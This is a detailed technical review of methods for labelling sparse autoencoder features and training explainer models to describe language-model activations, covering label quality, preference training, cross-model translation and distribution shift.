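Clarity equals 2P − 1, where P is the probability that a text written from the label activates the feature more strongly than a random text does. A clarity of 0.43 means P is about 0.72, where 0.5 would be chance. Puri and colleagues used their own scores to improve their prompts, so their labels had an advantage on this test. Still, the comparison suggests that some errors in the default labels come from the prompt and are easy to fix. Clarity also rose with better labelling models, from 0.51 with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to 0.58 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.61 with GPT-4o.

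Scores were lower for the larger SAE with both sets of labels. Puri and colleagues suspect that a larger SAE splits concepts more finely, which makes each feature harder to describe. If so, labels for the far larger SAEs that frontier models need may be worse than these.

### Features with no clear pattern

A label can score badly because the labelling model made a mistake or because the feature is active on texts that have nothing in common. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built software to help experts tell these cases apart, and tried it on the SAE that includes the Dart feature, for layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B.

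Each feature came with 20 active texts, five from each quarter of its activation range. It also had three labels, written by Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and each label had three automatic scores. Three researchers with experience in interpretability worked separately for about two hours each. They sorted features into five groups:

- well explained
- missed syntax (the labels omit a shared surface pattern, such as a prefix)
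- missed context (the labels omit a shared topic or tone)
- noisy (the active texts have no coherent pattern)
- incoherent splitting (two features divide one concept arbitrarily)

In one example of splitting, a feature is active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own feature. Each feature's label looks accurate until someone compares the two.

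Each expert sorted 85 to 106 features into final groups by hand, and a classifier trained on that expert's choices sorted the rest. Across the three experts, 45% to 51% of features fell into the well-explained group and 43% to 46% into the noisy group. Only 5% to 9% had a clear pattern that the labels missed.

These percentages are rough. One author, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, made a reference by carefully classifying the 233 features that the experts had sorted by hand. The experts' choices agreed with this reference moderately well, averaging an F1 score of 0.60 to 0.65 across the groups, but the classifiers' choices scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The software also puts features with low automatic scores directly into the failure group. Kim and colleagues set the default cutoff partly to balance the two sides, so a split near 50% is not strong evidence on its own.

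The finding that most failures are noisy features is better supported. Among the failures that experts sorted by hand and blamed on either the feature or its label, they judged the feature noisy 61 times and said the label missed a pattern 20 times. However, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some "noisy" features may be polysemantic, or may have a clear effect on the output but no clear pattern in the input, so the labels could be responsible for some of these failures too.

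A rule based only on automatic scores classed 58% of the noisy features as well explained, so these scores are a poor way to filter out such features. He and colleagues trained an explainer on 10,000 features from this same SAE, using the default GPT-4o-mini labels. If the experts' totals are roughly right, more than 4,000 of those labels describe features with no clear pattern. An explainer trained on them would learn to give confident labels even to features like these.

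### Can an explainer be better than its labels?

An explainer can in principle be more accurate than the labels it learns from, if the errors in those labels are independent. It learns one function for all the vectors, so it tends to give similar labels to similar vectors, and correct labels on neighboring vectors can outweigh a mistake in one training label. For example, if five features have nearly the same direction and meaning, and each has an independent 30% chance of a wrong label, the majority of the five labels will be right about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for a single label.

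Five labels give no such gain if they share the same error. GPT-4o-mini writes all the default labels from the same kind of evidence, so it is likely to repeat its mistakes. One example from He and colleagues is a pair of features in Llama-3.1-8B, one for HTML and CSS styling and the other for code that sets up databases. Their vectors are far apart, but both default labels begin with "technical terms related to" and end with a broad area of software. An explainer trained on many such labels will learn to write equally broad ones.

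He and colleagues first trained an explainer to imitate the default labels, then trained it in two further stages. On layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the default labels had an input score of 49.0 and the finished explainer scored 68.0. The first of these further stages added 20.3 points, so the explainer had scored at most 47.7 after imitation alone. This is one layer of one model, but it suggests that averaging did little to correct the labels. Filtering the labels before training, as *SAEVerbalizer* does, could remove some of the errors but can't supply correct labels.

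### Training on measured activations

He and colleagues get the missing information from the target model. Their method, SAEExplainer, adds two rounds of training on measured activations after the imitation stage.

For each of 5,000 new features in Gemma-2-9B, the explainer proposes six different labels. Another language model writes four texts of 15 to 30 words for each label, without seeing the feature. The target processes the texts, and the label's score is the highest activation of the feature on any token:

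s(label) = max(a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄)

Here aᵢ is the feature's highest activation on text i. The label with the highest score becomes the preferred answer, and the rejected answer is the best of the labels that score at least 15% lower. For instance, if the six labels score 80, 74, 60, 20, 0 and 0, the preferred label is the 80 and the rejected label is the 60, because 74 is too close to 80 to count as worse. A fairly good rejected label forces the explainer to learn finer distinctions than an obvious failure would.

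The explainer then trains on the pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way of training language models on comparisons. For a preferred label w and a rejected label l, DPO minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

π is the probability that the explainer now gives to a label, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this round of training. σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred label gains probability relative to the rejected one. The constant β, set to 0.1 in the first round, controls how strongly the training holds the explainer to its starting point.

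In the second round, the improved explainer proposes new labels, usually for the same features, and the process repeats. For a feature about shipbuilding in Llama-3.1-8B, the label after imitation was "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the test texts written from it activated the feature strongly. After the first round, the label also mentioned shipbuilding and the fates of ship classes, and 80% of the texts written from it activated the feature strongly. The final label mentions the Royal Navy and cancelled ships, and all of the texts written from it activated the feature strongly.

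The whole process takes about ten hours on one GPU for each layer of an 8- or 9-billion-parameter model, mostly to produce the pairs. Afterwards, the explainer can label a new feature in a single attempt. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses activations differently. It proposes several explanations for a feature, designs experiments to test them and revises them based on the results. It has to repeat the experiments for every feature.

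An explainer trained with measured activations still needs decent labels at the start. When He et al. halved the number of features in the imitation stage to 5,000 and used the other 5,000 as new material for the second preference round, all the scores they reported got worse. The method also drops a feature if none of its six labels produces a strong enough activation, or if their scores are too similar. Noisy features will often fail this test, so the explainer gets little feedback on them and never learns to report that a feature has no clear pattern.

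### How much better are the new labels?

He and colleagues tested the explainer on 300 features per layer that it had not seen in training. The main measure was generative accuracy, defined here as the percentage of ten new texts, written from the label, on which the feature reaches at least half of its highest activation in Neuronpedia's records:

| Target and layer | Default labels | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
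|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 38.9 | 46.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 27.8 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 33.9 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 | 27.9 | 49.7 | 46.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 10 | 37.6 | 44.4 | 35.3 | 53.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 22 | 16.2 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 26.6 |

The explainer clearly beat the labels it had learned from in every layer. Better labels can provide much of this improvement without training an explainer. For the two smaller models, labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 76% to 89% of the explainer's gain over the default labels. They achieved only 42% and 25% of it in the two layers of Gemma-2-27B, so measured activations had the greatest advantage in the largest model. Even there, nearly three quarters of the texts for layer 22 failed to activate the feature strongly. Nobody has tried the method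 on a frontier model.

A text may also fail because of the feature rather than the label. According to *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), many features that seem easy to interpret aren't reliably active on texts that fit their description. Even perfect labels may therefore not reach a generative accuracy of 100.

The lead over the strongest alternatives is fairly small. In significance tests on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, He et al. measured an advantage of 5.9 points over GPT-5's labels, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2 to 9.7. The scores in their main comparison imply a gap of only 3.9 points. They did not run the significance test against Claude's labels, which scored higher than GPT-5's.

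For the Dart feature, the new label lists Dart, its core library, the app framework Flutter and several programming terms. A text written from this label produced an activation of 135.5, above the maximum of 80.6 that Neuronpedia had recorded for the feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence that the new label is right. The new label is much better than the old one, but the text packs nearly all the listed terms into one sentence, so it doesn't show which of them caused the high activation.

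In a second example, GPT-5 labelled a feature as third-person verbs ending in "-s", but the feature stayed inactive on a text with several such verbs. The new label describes film titles containing "Hates", and a text listing three such titles produced an activation of 12.4, about four times the recorded maximum. Testing an ordinary sentence such as "She hates the rain" would help show whether the feature responds to the film titles or only to the word.

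### Does the reward favor narrow labels?

The training reward and generative accuracy measure nearly the same thing, which is how strongly texts written from the label activate the feature. He and colleagues used different prompts for the two so that the explainer couldn't just adapt to one prompt. But a label that exploits a weakness in the reward would probably also score well on generative accuracy.

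Neither score measures whether a label omits other things that activate the feature. Suppose 40% of a feature's active texts are about Dart, with activations near 80, and the other 60% are about other code for mobile apps, with activations near 30. The label "Dart" covers 40% of the active texts, while "Dart and other mobile app code" covers them all. If half the texts written from the complete label are about Dart, at least one of four texts will be about Dart 94% of the time, so the two labels usually get the same reward. The other 6% of the time, the narrow label gets a higher reward. With a threshold of 40, the narrow label's generative accuracy is 100% and the complete label's is 50%.

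Taking the highest of four activations also makes the reward lenient towards broad labels. If only a quarter of the texts written from a vague label activate the feature strongly, the label still has a 68% chance of a high reward. The reward therefore works best for filtering out labels whose texts almost never activate the feature strongly, such as the old one for Dart.

He and colleagues found signs of this problem when they varied the number of labels the explainer proposes for each feature. Increasing the number from two to ten raised generative accuracy but lowered the output score. They argue that with more labels to choose from, it is easier to find one with an extremely high activation, and that such labels tend to have a narrower meaning. They used six as a compromise.

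Their other measures only partly address the objection. Both the input score and the gap in activation between texts that should and shouldn't activate the feature use texts written from the label. The prompt for these tests also specifies that the inactive texts be completely unrelated to the label, so neither measure tests the label's boundaries.

The output score is more independent because it depends on what the target generates when the feature is amplified. SAEExplainer scored 3.7 to 15 points higher than the default labels in all six layers, and higher than GPT-5 and Claude in five. This is evidence that the new labels describe more than a word that happens to produce a high activation. But a narrow label can still pass, because the alternatives are random features.

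He and colleagues also looked for the kind of collision that McCann found in human labels. They took the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar vectors and measured what share of them were also among the 10% with the most similar labels. If labels were unrelated to vectors, that share would be about 10%. It was 15.9% for the default labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's. This suggests that the new labels are less generic, but SAEExplainer has a built-in advantage because it writes its labels from the vectors. It would tend to describe very different vectors differently even if both descriptions were wrong.

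The human test is the best evidence that the labels are accurate. For each of 50 features, three people saw a label and two texts, one that strongly activated the feature and one that was similar in meaning but left it inactive, so a vague label was little help. On average, they picked the activating text 43.7 times out of 50 with SAEExplainer's labels, 40.7 with Claude's, 37.3 with GPT-5's and 31.0 with the default labels, compared with 25 expected from guessing.

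However, the active texts in this test were all strong examples, so a label that names only the strongest trigger could still do well. Researchers would need to test the new labels on natural texts from the whole activation range to see how much they leave out. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* does this for ordinary labels, but He and colleagues report no such test for the new ones. Adding these texts to the training reward might also help, since the explainer would then lose points for every meaning it left out.

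## Can one model describe another's internals as well as its own?

A model can describe another model's internals about as well as its own if the two represent text in nearly the same way. Otherwise it usually does worse, and being larger doesn't make up for the difference. An explainer from another model family can score well on features like those it was trained on but fail on other vectors from the same target. Most of the tests used explainers at least as large as their targets, so they provide little evidence of whether a small model could label a frontier model's features.

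### The privileged access hypothesis

Li and colleagues at Transluce and MIT propose that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. They call this advantage privileged access. Strictly speaking, the explainer is a fine-tuned copy of the target model, which stays fixed.

Their main target was Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five models to write the Neuronpedia labels of its SAE features:

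- a copy of Llama-3.1-8B
- Llama-3-8B, an earlier release with the same architecture and very similar training
- Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version
- Llama-3.1-70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters
- Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size that Alibaba trained on different data

The explainers then described three kinds of vector. The first was 1,550 features they had not seen in training, from the same SAE. The second was whole activations from the target as it read web text. The third was differences between two activations, such as the activation for "Paris is the capital of" minus the activation for "Rome is the capital of".

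For the unseen features, GPT-4.1-mini rated how closely each new label matched the existing one. Descriptions of all three kinds of vector also got a simulator score. For a whole activation, this score measures how well the description predicts which other tokens have target activations that point strongly in the same direction.

Li and colleagues compared the explainers with two simpler methods. A nearest-neighbour lookup copies the label of the training feature whose direction is most similar. SelfIE uses Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning. In the table, all scores are out of 100, and "similarity" measures how closely the target's features follow the same pattern of activity in the explainer:

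| Explainer | Similarity | Match with existing label | Unseen features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (LoRA) | – | 76.0 | 45.6 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 93.7 | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.6 | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 54.3 | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
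| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | – | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1 | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | – | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| SelfIE | – | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Existing labels | – | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and restricts how each of a model's matrices can change. Using it made little difference for the 8B model.

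### A good score on features can hide a failure

On unseen features, Qwen3-8B scored 40.6, not far behind the Llama copy's 45.1. On whole activations, Qwen scored only 21.1, compared with 49.7 for the Llama copy and 38.9 for the nearest-neighbour lookup, which simply reuses the label of the most similar training feature. A developer who tested the Qwen explainer only on unseen features would have missed this weakness.

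This is probably because the unseen features come from the same dictionary as the training features. An explainer can learn which directions go with which labels without learning how the rest of the target's activation space is organised. A whole activation is a sum of many features, so it doesn't resemble any of the training examples. The Llama copy already processes such vectors when it runs normally, while Qwen has to rely on what it learned from single features.

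Using a larger explainer didn't compensate for this. With a randomly initialized projection, Llama-3.1-70B scored 39.5 on unseen features and 12.6 on whole activations, the lowest score of any method. Training the projection beforehand to match the two models' activations raised these scores to 45.2 and 33.8. The 70B model then equalled the 8B copy on features, but on whole activations it scored 16 points below the copy and also below the lookup.

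Two details of the setup may exaggerate the gap. Li and colleagues trained the 70B model with LoRA, which also restricted how far its projection could move from a random start. They also report no pre-trained projection for Qwen, the change that helped the 70B model most. Qwen3-8B might do considerably better with a good projection, but the 70B result suggests it would still trail the copy.

The existing labels scored 43.3, slightly less than the copy that had learned from them. This fits the evidence that an explainer trained only to imitate labels ends up about as good as they are. A low match with an existing label therefore isn't always the explainer's fault. Li and colleagues examined 100 predictions with the lowest rating. They blamed about 44% on a poor existing label, 11% on the judge and 18% on features that are almost never active, which left about 27% as clear mistakes by the explainer.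 In one case, the existing label described technical terms in computing, but the feature was active on phrases such as "rather than". The explainer had correctly described it as marking comparisons and contrasts.

Similarity to the target matters more when labels are scarce. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its own final scores, compared with 71% to 89% for the Llama copy. On whole activations, Qwen scored about 10 points and the Llama copy about 44. A laboratory that can pay for only a small set of careful labels therefore has a strong reason to start from a copy or close relative of the target.

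### Self-knowledge or a shared space?

Llama-3-8B, a different model from the target, did as well as the target's own copy on every measure. When Li and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Gemma-2-9B as the target, the copy's labels scored 43.5 for matching the existing ones, while the chat version of Gemma scored 57.1. They attribute the chat version's higher score to abilities it gained from instruction training. Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5, barely above a lookup at 33.1.

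The hypothesis, read literally, fails for Gemma, because another model explained the target better than the target's copy did. A weaker version, that the best explainers are the target and its close relatives, holds for both targets. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this results from architecture and is not evidence of introspection. A model already computes in its own representational space, whereas any other model needs the vectors translated first. Llama-3-8B's results favour this reading. If this reading is right, a good enough translation could give other models much of the same advantage.

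Li and colleagues also tested two tasks that go beyond labelling. Activation patching swaps activations between two sentences, as in Huang and colleagues' causal test, and the explainer has to predict whether the target's answer changes, and to what. For example, the target might process "Paris is the capital of" with an activation from "Rome is the capital of" and answer "Italy". In hint removal, the target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer predicts what the target would answer without it. These are the percentages of predictions that were exactly right:

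| Task | Target | Copy of the target | Other model | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Hint removal | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Hint removal | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

The "other model" is Llama for the Qwen target and Qwen for the Llama target. The copy was more accurate every time, but mostly for a different reason than in the labelling task. When Li and colleagues trained the patching explainers without the activation, the Qwen copy still got 59.9% right and the Llama copy 45.2%, both higher than the other model scored with the activation. In hint removal, no explainer receives an activation. A copy of the target can answer the question itself, and its answer is a good guide to what the target would answer without the hint. These two tasks are therefore better evidence that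 a copy can predict the target's behaviour than that it can read the target's internals.

Other evidence on predicting behaviour is mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on identical data about their own behaviour and about each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, cites a similar result in which models could judge their own sampling temperature (which controls how random their output is) no better than they could judge other models'. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped to predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families did. None of these studies gave the explainer a vector to interpret, so they don't show whether a copy labels features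 better.

### Larger explainers and cleaner labels

*SAEVerbalizer* tests how well explainers of different sizes label features of their own models, using the chat versions of Gemma 3 with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters. The explainer receives a feature's direction at the layer the feature came from. Training changes only the later layers, so the direction keeps its original meaning.

Before training, the researchers inspected 200 random features from a layer of the 27B model. For 155, the texts that activated the feature most strongly had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, the Neuronpedia label was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22. So only 11.5% of the features had both a clear pattern and an accurate label. In *DECODE*, by contrast, experts judged half the features in a much smaller SAE to be well explained. The difference may come partly from the SAE and partly from the standard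 of judgment.

To remove bad labels, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model rated every label against the feature's strongest examples, in two rounds. A label was kept if it was specific, the examples shared a consistent pattern, and at least seven of eight examples fitted it. The test features had to pass the same filter, so the results apply to features that are unusually easy to describe. An explainer would probably do worse on a random sample.

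A judge then decided whether each new label agreed with the existing one. The table gives the percentage that agreed after training on 12,000 labels per explainer:

| Position of the layer | 1B | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a quarter of the way through | 19.6 | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Halfway | 18.7 | 29.4 | 39.4 |
| About two thirds | 8.9 | 21.9 | 40.3 |
| About 85% | 3.9 | 11.2 | 24.5 |

The best explainer, trained on 48,000 labels, reached 52.3% agreement, compared with 1.6% for the same model without training. The first 1,500 labels accounted for most of the gain, raising agreement to 36.4%.

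Agreement rose with model size, but each explainer labelled its own model's features, so the explainer and the target changed together. Larger models may be better explainers, or the 27B model's features may be easier to describe. The decline in later layers is plausibly due to the method, because a direction inserted at a late layer passes through few further layers before the explainer produces words. Li and colleagues avoid this by inserting every vector at the explainer's input, whichever layer it came from.

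Agreement with an existing label also doesn't prove that the explainer's label is right. The judge accepts a label that is broader or narrower than the existing one, or only strongly associated with it. The explainer called one feature "lively atmosphere", and its existing label is "energetic social activities and atmospheres". These are close in meaning, but neither identifies the word "lively", which is always the token that activates the feature most, including in texts about debates and music. For another feature, though, the explainer's label "forever" fits the examples better than the existing label about lasting and eternal states.

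The trained 27B explainer also worked on a second SAE for the same layer, without further training. It agreed with 64.4% of the existing labels, but the test used different features, so the higher score doesn't mean it did better on the new SAE. Both SAEs describe the same activation space, and the explainer needed no translation between them. In selected examples, it also combined features. When the researchers inserted the directions for "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee" together, it wrote "love of coffee", which a lookup of single features couldn't have produced. Combining two features is still much simpler than describing a whole activation, which *SAEVerbalizer* does not test.

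### Translating between models

If representations differ mainly in their coordinates, a simple translator might be enough to let one explainer read several models. *SAEVerbalizer* fits a linear adapter between a layer of a smaller Gemma model and the matching layer of the 27B model:

A(x) = Wx + b

Both models process the same ordinary text, and the adapter learns to turn the smaller model's activation x into the larger model's activation on the same token. It needs no labels. To translate a feature's direction v, the researchers use the change that v makes to the adapter's output:

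A(x + v) − A(x) = Wv

The offset b cancels, so only W matters for a feature. The 27B explainer then labels Wv as if it were one of its own model's features. The next table compares this with explainers built from the smaller models themselves and trained on 24,000 labels of their own features. The two columns of scores use features sampled from the whole SAE, with a stricter filter for the second:

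| Features from | Explainer | Standard filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B model | 1B | 17.6 | 14.7 |
| 1B model | 27B with adapter | 18.2 | 17.4 |
| 4B model | 4B | 37.6 | 39.4 |
| 4B model | 27B with adapter | 32.8 | 32.1 |

The 27B explainer described the 1B model's features slightly better than the 1B model did, though part of that advantage could be chance, and it did worse than the 4B model on the 4B model's features. Its far greater size brought little benefit once it had to read translated vectors. Still, the adapter let it label both smaller models' features without having seen any labels for them. The test was relatively easy, since the models belong to one family and split text into the same tokens.

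In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) try translating activations between model families. Each model gets one linear adapter into a shared space and another out of it, trained so that different models' activations for the same text are close together in that space. Adding a new model only requires fitting its own two adapters on unlabelled text. They used the adapters to send activations from five other models to an unchanged natural language autoencoder built for Qwen2.5-7B.

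A classifier used the explanations to identify which of nine kinds of text, such as mathematics or toxic comments, the target model had processed. It was trained on explanations of Qwen2.5-7B's own activations and was right 95.3% of the time on that model. On explanations of translated activations from the other five models, it was right 84.9% to 94.4% of the time.

OLMo-2-7B scored lowest, and nearly all of its shortfall was in the sentiment category. The classifier recognised 6% of the sentiment texts from OLMo's explanations, compared with 100% from Qwen's own. The sentiment information had reached the shared space, where a simple probe could still find it. A common check, which compares the activation rebuilt from the explanation with the one Qwen2.5-7B produced on the same text, would have missed the problem because OLMo had the closest match of all the translated models. A translator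 can therefore look good on average and still lose almost all of one kind of content.

Linear translation also doesn't work for every model. Kim, Mun and Han first fitted a linear map between Llama-3.2-3B and each of nine candidates, then used it to pick out the matching text from 4,096 possibilities. For four candidates, the map found the right text at least 98.6% of the time. For the other five, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B, it did so at most 4.7% of the time. The high accuracies reported above come only from models that passed this test or belong to the same families as those that did.

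A model that fails the test may still be readable from outside. The more elaborate adapter in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, trained together with its explainer, reads Gemma-3-4B about as well as Gemma-3-4B reads itself. However, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that reading across models with other methods generally failed or gave inconsistent results.

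### Small explainers on larger targets

Most trained explainers are at least as large as the models they describe. No published study appears to have tested a small explainer on the features of a much larger model, the case that would matter most for labelling a frontier model's features cheaply.

The closest evidence comes from *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, whose explainers answer questions about the text that produced an activation. Its 4-billion-parameter Qwen explainer scored at least as high on three larger targets as on one its own size. The scores, which measure similarity to the correct answers, were 0.354 on Gemma-3-4B, 0.355 on Gemma-3-12B, 0.369 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.377 on Yi-1.5-34B.

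Using an explainer from a different model also lowered scores only slightly. On Llama-3.1-8B, a Llama explainer of the same size as the target scored only 0.010 higher than the 4B Qwen explainer and gave the better answer on 51.5% of the test questions. The difference was larger for specific facts (0.421 against 0.402), and there was almost no difference for one-sentence summaries (0.317 against 0.319). A translated activation seems to lose details before it loses the general topic.

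These results look much better for cross-model reading than Qwen's score of 21.1 on whole activations in Li and colleagues' experiment, probably in part because the explainers had different training data. The Qwen explainer in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* learned from whole activations, and its test questions came from the same 15 sources as its training questions. Li and colleagues trained theirs on features, then tested it on whole activations. The small penalty in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* is therefore more comparable to Qwen's respectable score on unseen features, and may not stay small for unfamiliar kinds of vectors.

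Accuracy was also low in absolute terms. Two judge models checked samples of 50 answers from a 4B explainer describing its own model's internals. On factual questions, they rated the topic at least partly right in 64% to 70% of cases, but the details in only 24% to 30%. For instance, the explainer described a text about Syria moving its security forces out of parts of Lebanon as one about Lebanese forces entering a refugee camp. Two explainers can score about the same because both miss most of the details.

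Making the explainer larger helped somewhat. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, explainers of 0.6, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 0.323, 0.369, 0.368 and 0.388. Size made fairly little difference on classification questions and helped more on factual ones.

A small explainer also has shorter vectors. A linear projection from Llama-3.1-70B's 8,192 numbers to Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 must discard at least half of the independent directions. If two features differ only along discarded directions, the explainer receives identical input for both. Kim, Mun and Han measured this kind of loss when they passed activations through their 3,072-number shared space and back. Only 59% of the variance in Qwen3-14B's activations survived, compared with about 98% for Llama-3.2-3B, whose activations are 3,072 numbers long. The matching text was still almost always identifiable, so the loss affects detail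 more than topic. The adapter in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* can avoid this bottleneck because it first expands each activation into eight vectors of 2,560 numbers.

### Does an explainer need the target's abilities?

In general, an explainer probably doesn't need to be as capable as the target to label its features, because recognising a pattern is easier than doing everything the target can do with it. For example, a model that plays chess badly can still learn that a feature responds to chess openings. Li and colleagues' results support this, since the 8B Llama models described whole activations much better than the 70B model did.

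But an explainer does need to understand the concept that a feature represents. Suppose a frontier model has a feature that distinguishes two techniques of mathematical proof, and the small explainer can't tell them apart. It might label the feature "mathematical proofs", which is true but too broad, and a better projection wouldn't help. Training on careful labels could teach it the right words for the labeled features, but not for every similar feature in the target. The questions in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* don't test this, because they concern short texts that a small model can understand by itself. The explainer's descriptions would probably be least precise for features that only the most capable models have.

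Predicting what a target will do is harder. In the hint task, the explainer must predict the target's answers, including its mistakes. Qwen3-8B was the stronger explainer overall, but it predicted Llama's answers less well than Llama did. General ability is therefore not enough, and a much smaller model would often answer differently from a frontier model.

Reversing Li and colleagues' largest pair would test the labelling case directly. Llama-3.1-8B would label the features of Llama-3.1-70B through a pre-trained projection, and a copy of the 70B model would label the same features for comparison. The test would also need to include whole activations, because the small explainer could match the large one on unseen features and still fail on everything else.

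## What happens with rare or unfamiliar features?

A label can be accurate on the texts it came from and wrong on texts of another kind. An explainer given a feature unlike any in its training will also usually describe it in familiar terms, without indicating that the feature is unfamiliar. These problems are worst for rare features, because researchers have few examples for writing a label and even fewer for checking it. However, some features keep their meaning even on inputs as different from text as images, and explainers with few trainable parameters often do better on unfamiliar features. No published study appears to have measured how accurate labels are for the rare, safety-relevant features of a frontier model.

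### Three things that can change

Distribution shift can affect a label in three places:

- **The inputs to the target.** A feature may respond to several things, only one of which was common in the texts behind the label. The label then fits the old texts but not the new ones.
- **The SAE's dictionary.** The target may represent new inputs along directions that the dictionary covers poorly. A feature may then stay inactive when its concept is present, or its direction may no longer match what the target uses. Better wording can't repair this.
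- **The units given to the explainer.** An explainer trained on one SAE may have to describe features from another SAE, or whole activations, where Li and colleagues' Qwen explainer did so badly. The feature may be fine, but the explainer writes the wrong words for it.

A label's recall can fall when the inputs change, even if the feature doesn't. Suppose a feature is active on both song titles and dated events. In the texts used for labelling, 95% of those that activate it are about songs, so the label "song titles" has a recall of 95%. In a collection of history articles, only 5% of the texts that activate it are about songs, so recall falls to 5%. A new label based on both collections would solve the problem. If the dictionary no longer fits, someone has to retrain or adjust the SAE. If the units are unfamiliar, the explainer needs more training.

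### One neuron, three apparent meanings

The classic example of changed inputs comes from BERT, an early Google language model. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in the model's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and bags. Each set would support a confident label for the neuron, but the three labels would have nothing in common.

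Other neurons behaved in the same way. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of random sets. They counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. They also found patterns in 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions. A clear pattern among the strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a meaning of its own.

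Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction in one dataset therefore tend to be close together and share a topic.

The researchers also looked for directions with a stable meaning by checking whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activity rose. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed it in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce, so some directions keep part of their meaning.

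BERT is a small, old model, and these percentages don't apply to SAE features. But SAE labels also usually come from the strongest examples in one body of text, so an explainer trained on them can inherit that text's gaps, even if it reads only vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets.

### When the dictionary no longer fits

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, study what happens to the dictionary when the inputs change. By "explainer" they mean the SAE itself, or a transcoder, a similar network that predicts a layer's output from its input. They describe the directions the target uses with the matrix

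M = E[hhᵀ]

Here h is an activation and E is an average over inputs. The leading eigenvectors of M are the directions along which activations are largest on average. Let Π_new be the projection onto the r leading directions for the new inputs, and Π_dict the projection onto the r leading directions of the dictionary. The faithfulness gap is the distance between them:

Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖

If the dictionary's leading directions match those of the old inputs, the change in the activations limits the gap:

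Δ ≤ (2/γ_old) ‖M_new − M_old‖

γ_old is the difference between eigenvalues r and r + 1 of M_old. The limit is loose when this difference is small, because the old inputs then had no clear boundary between the directions that mattered and the rest.

The gap in turn limits how much of the new activations the dictionary's leading directions miss. Let L be the average squared length of the missing part, and L* the lowest value that any r directions could achieve. Then

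(γ_new/2) Δ² ≤ L − L* ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2) Δ²

γ_new is the same difference for M_new, and λ₁ and λ_d are its largest and smallest eigenvalues. As a toy example, take activations with two numbers and keep one direction. On new inputs, the average squared size is 10 along the main direction and 2 across it. If the dictionary's direction is off by 30 degrees, Δ² is 2 sin² 30°, or 0.5. Both limits equal (8/2) × 0.5 = 2, so the dictionary misses 4 units instead of the unavoidable 2.

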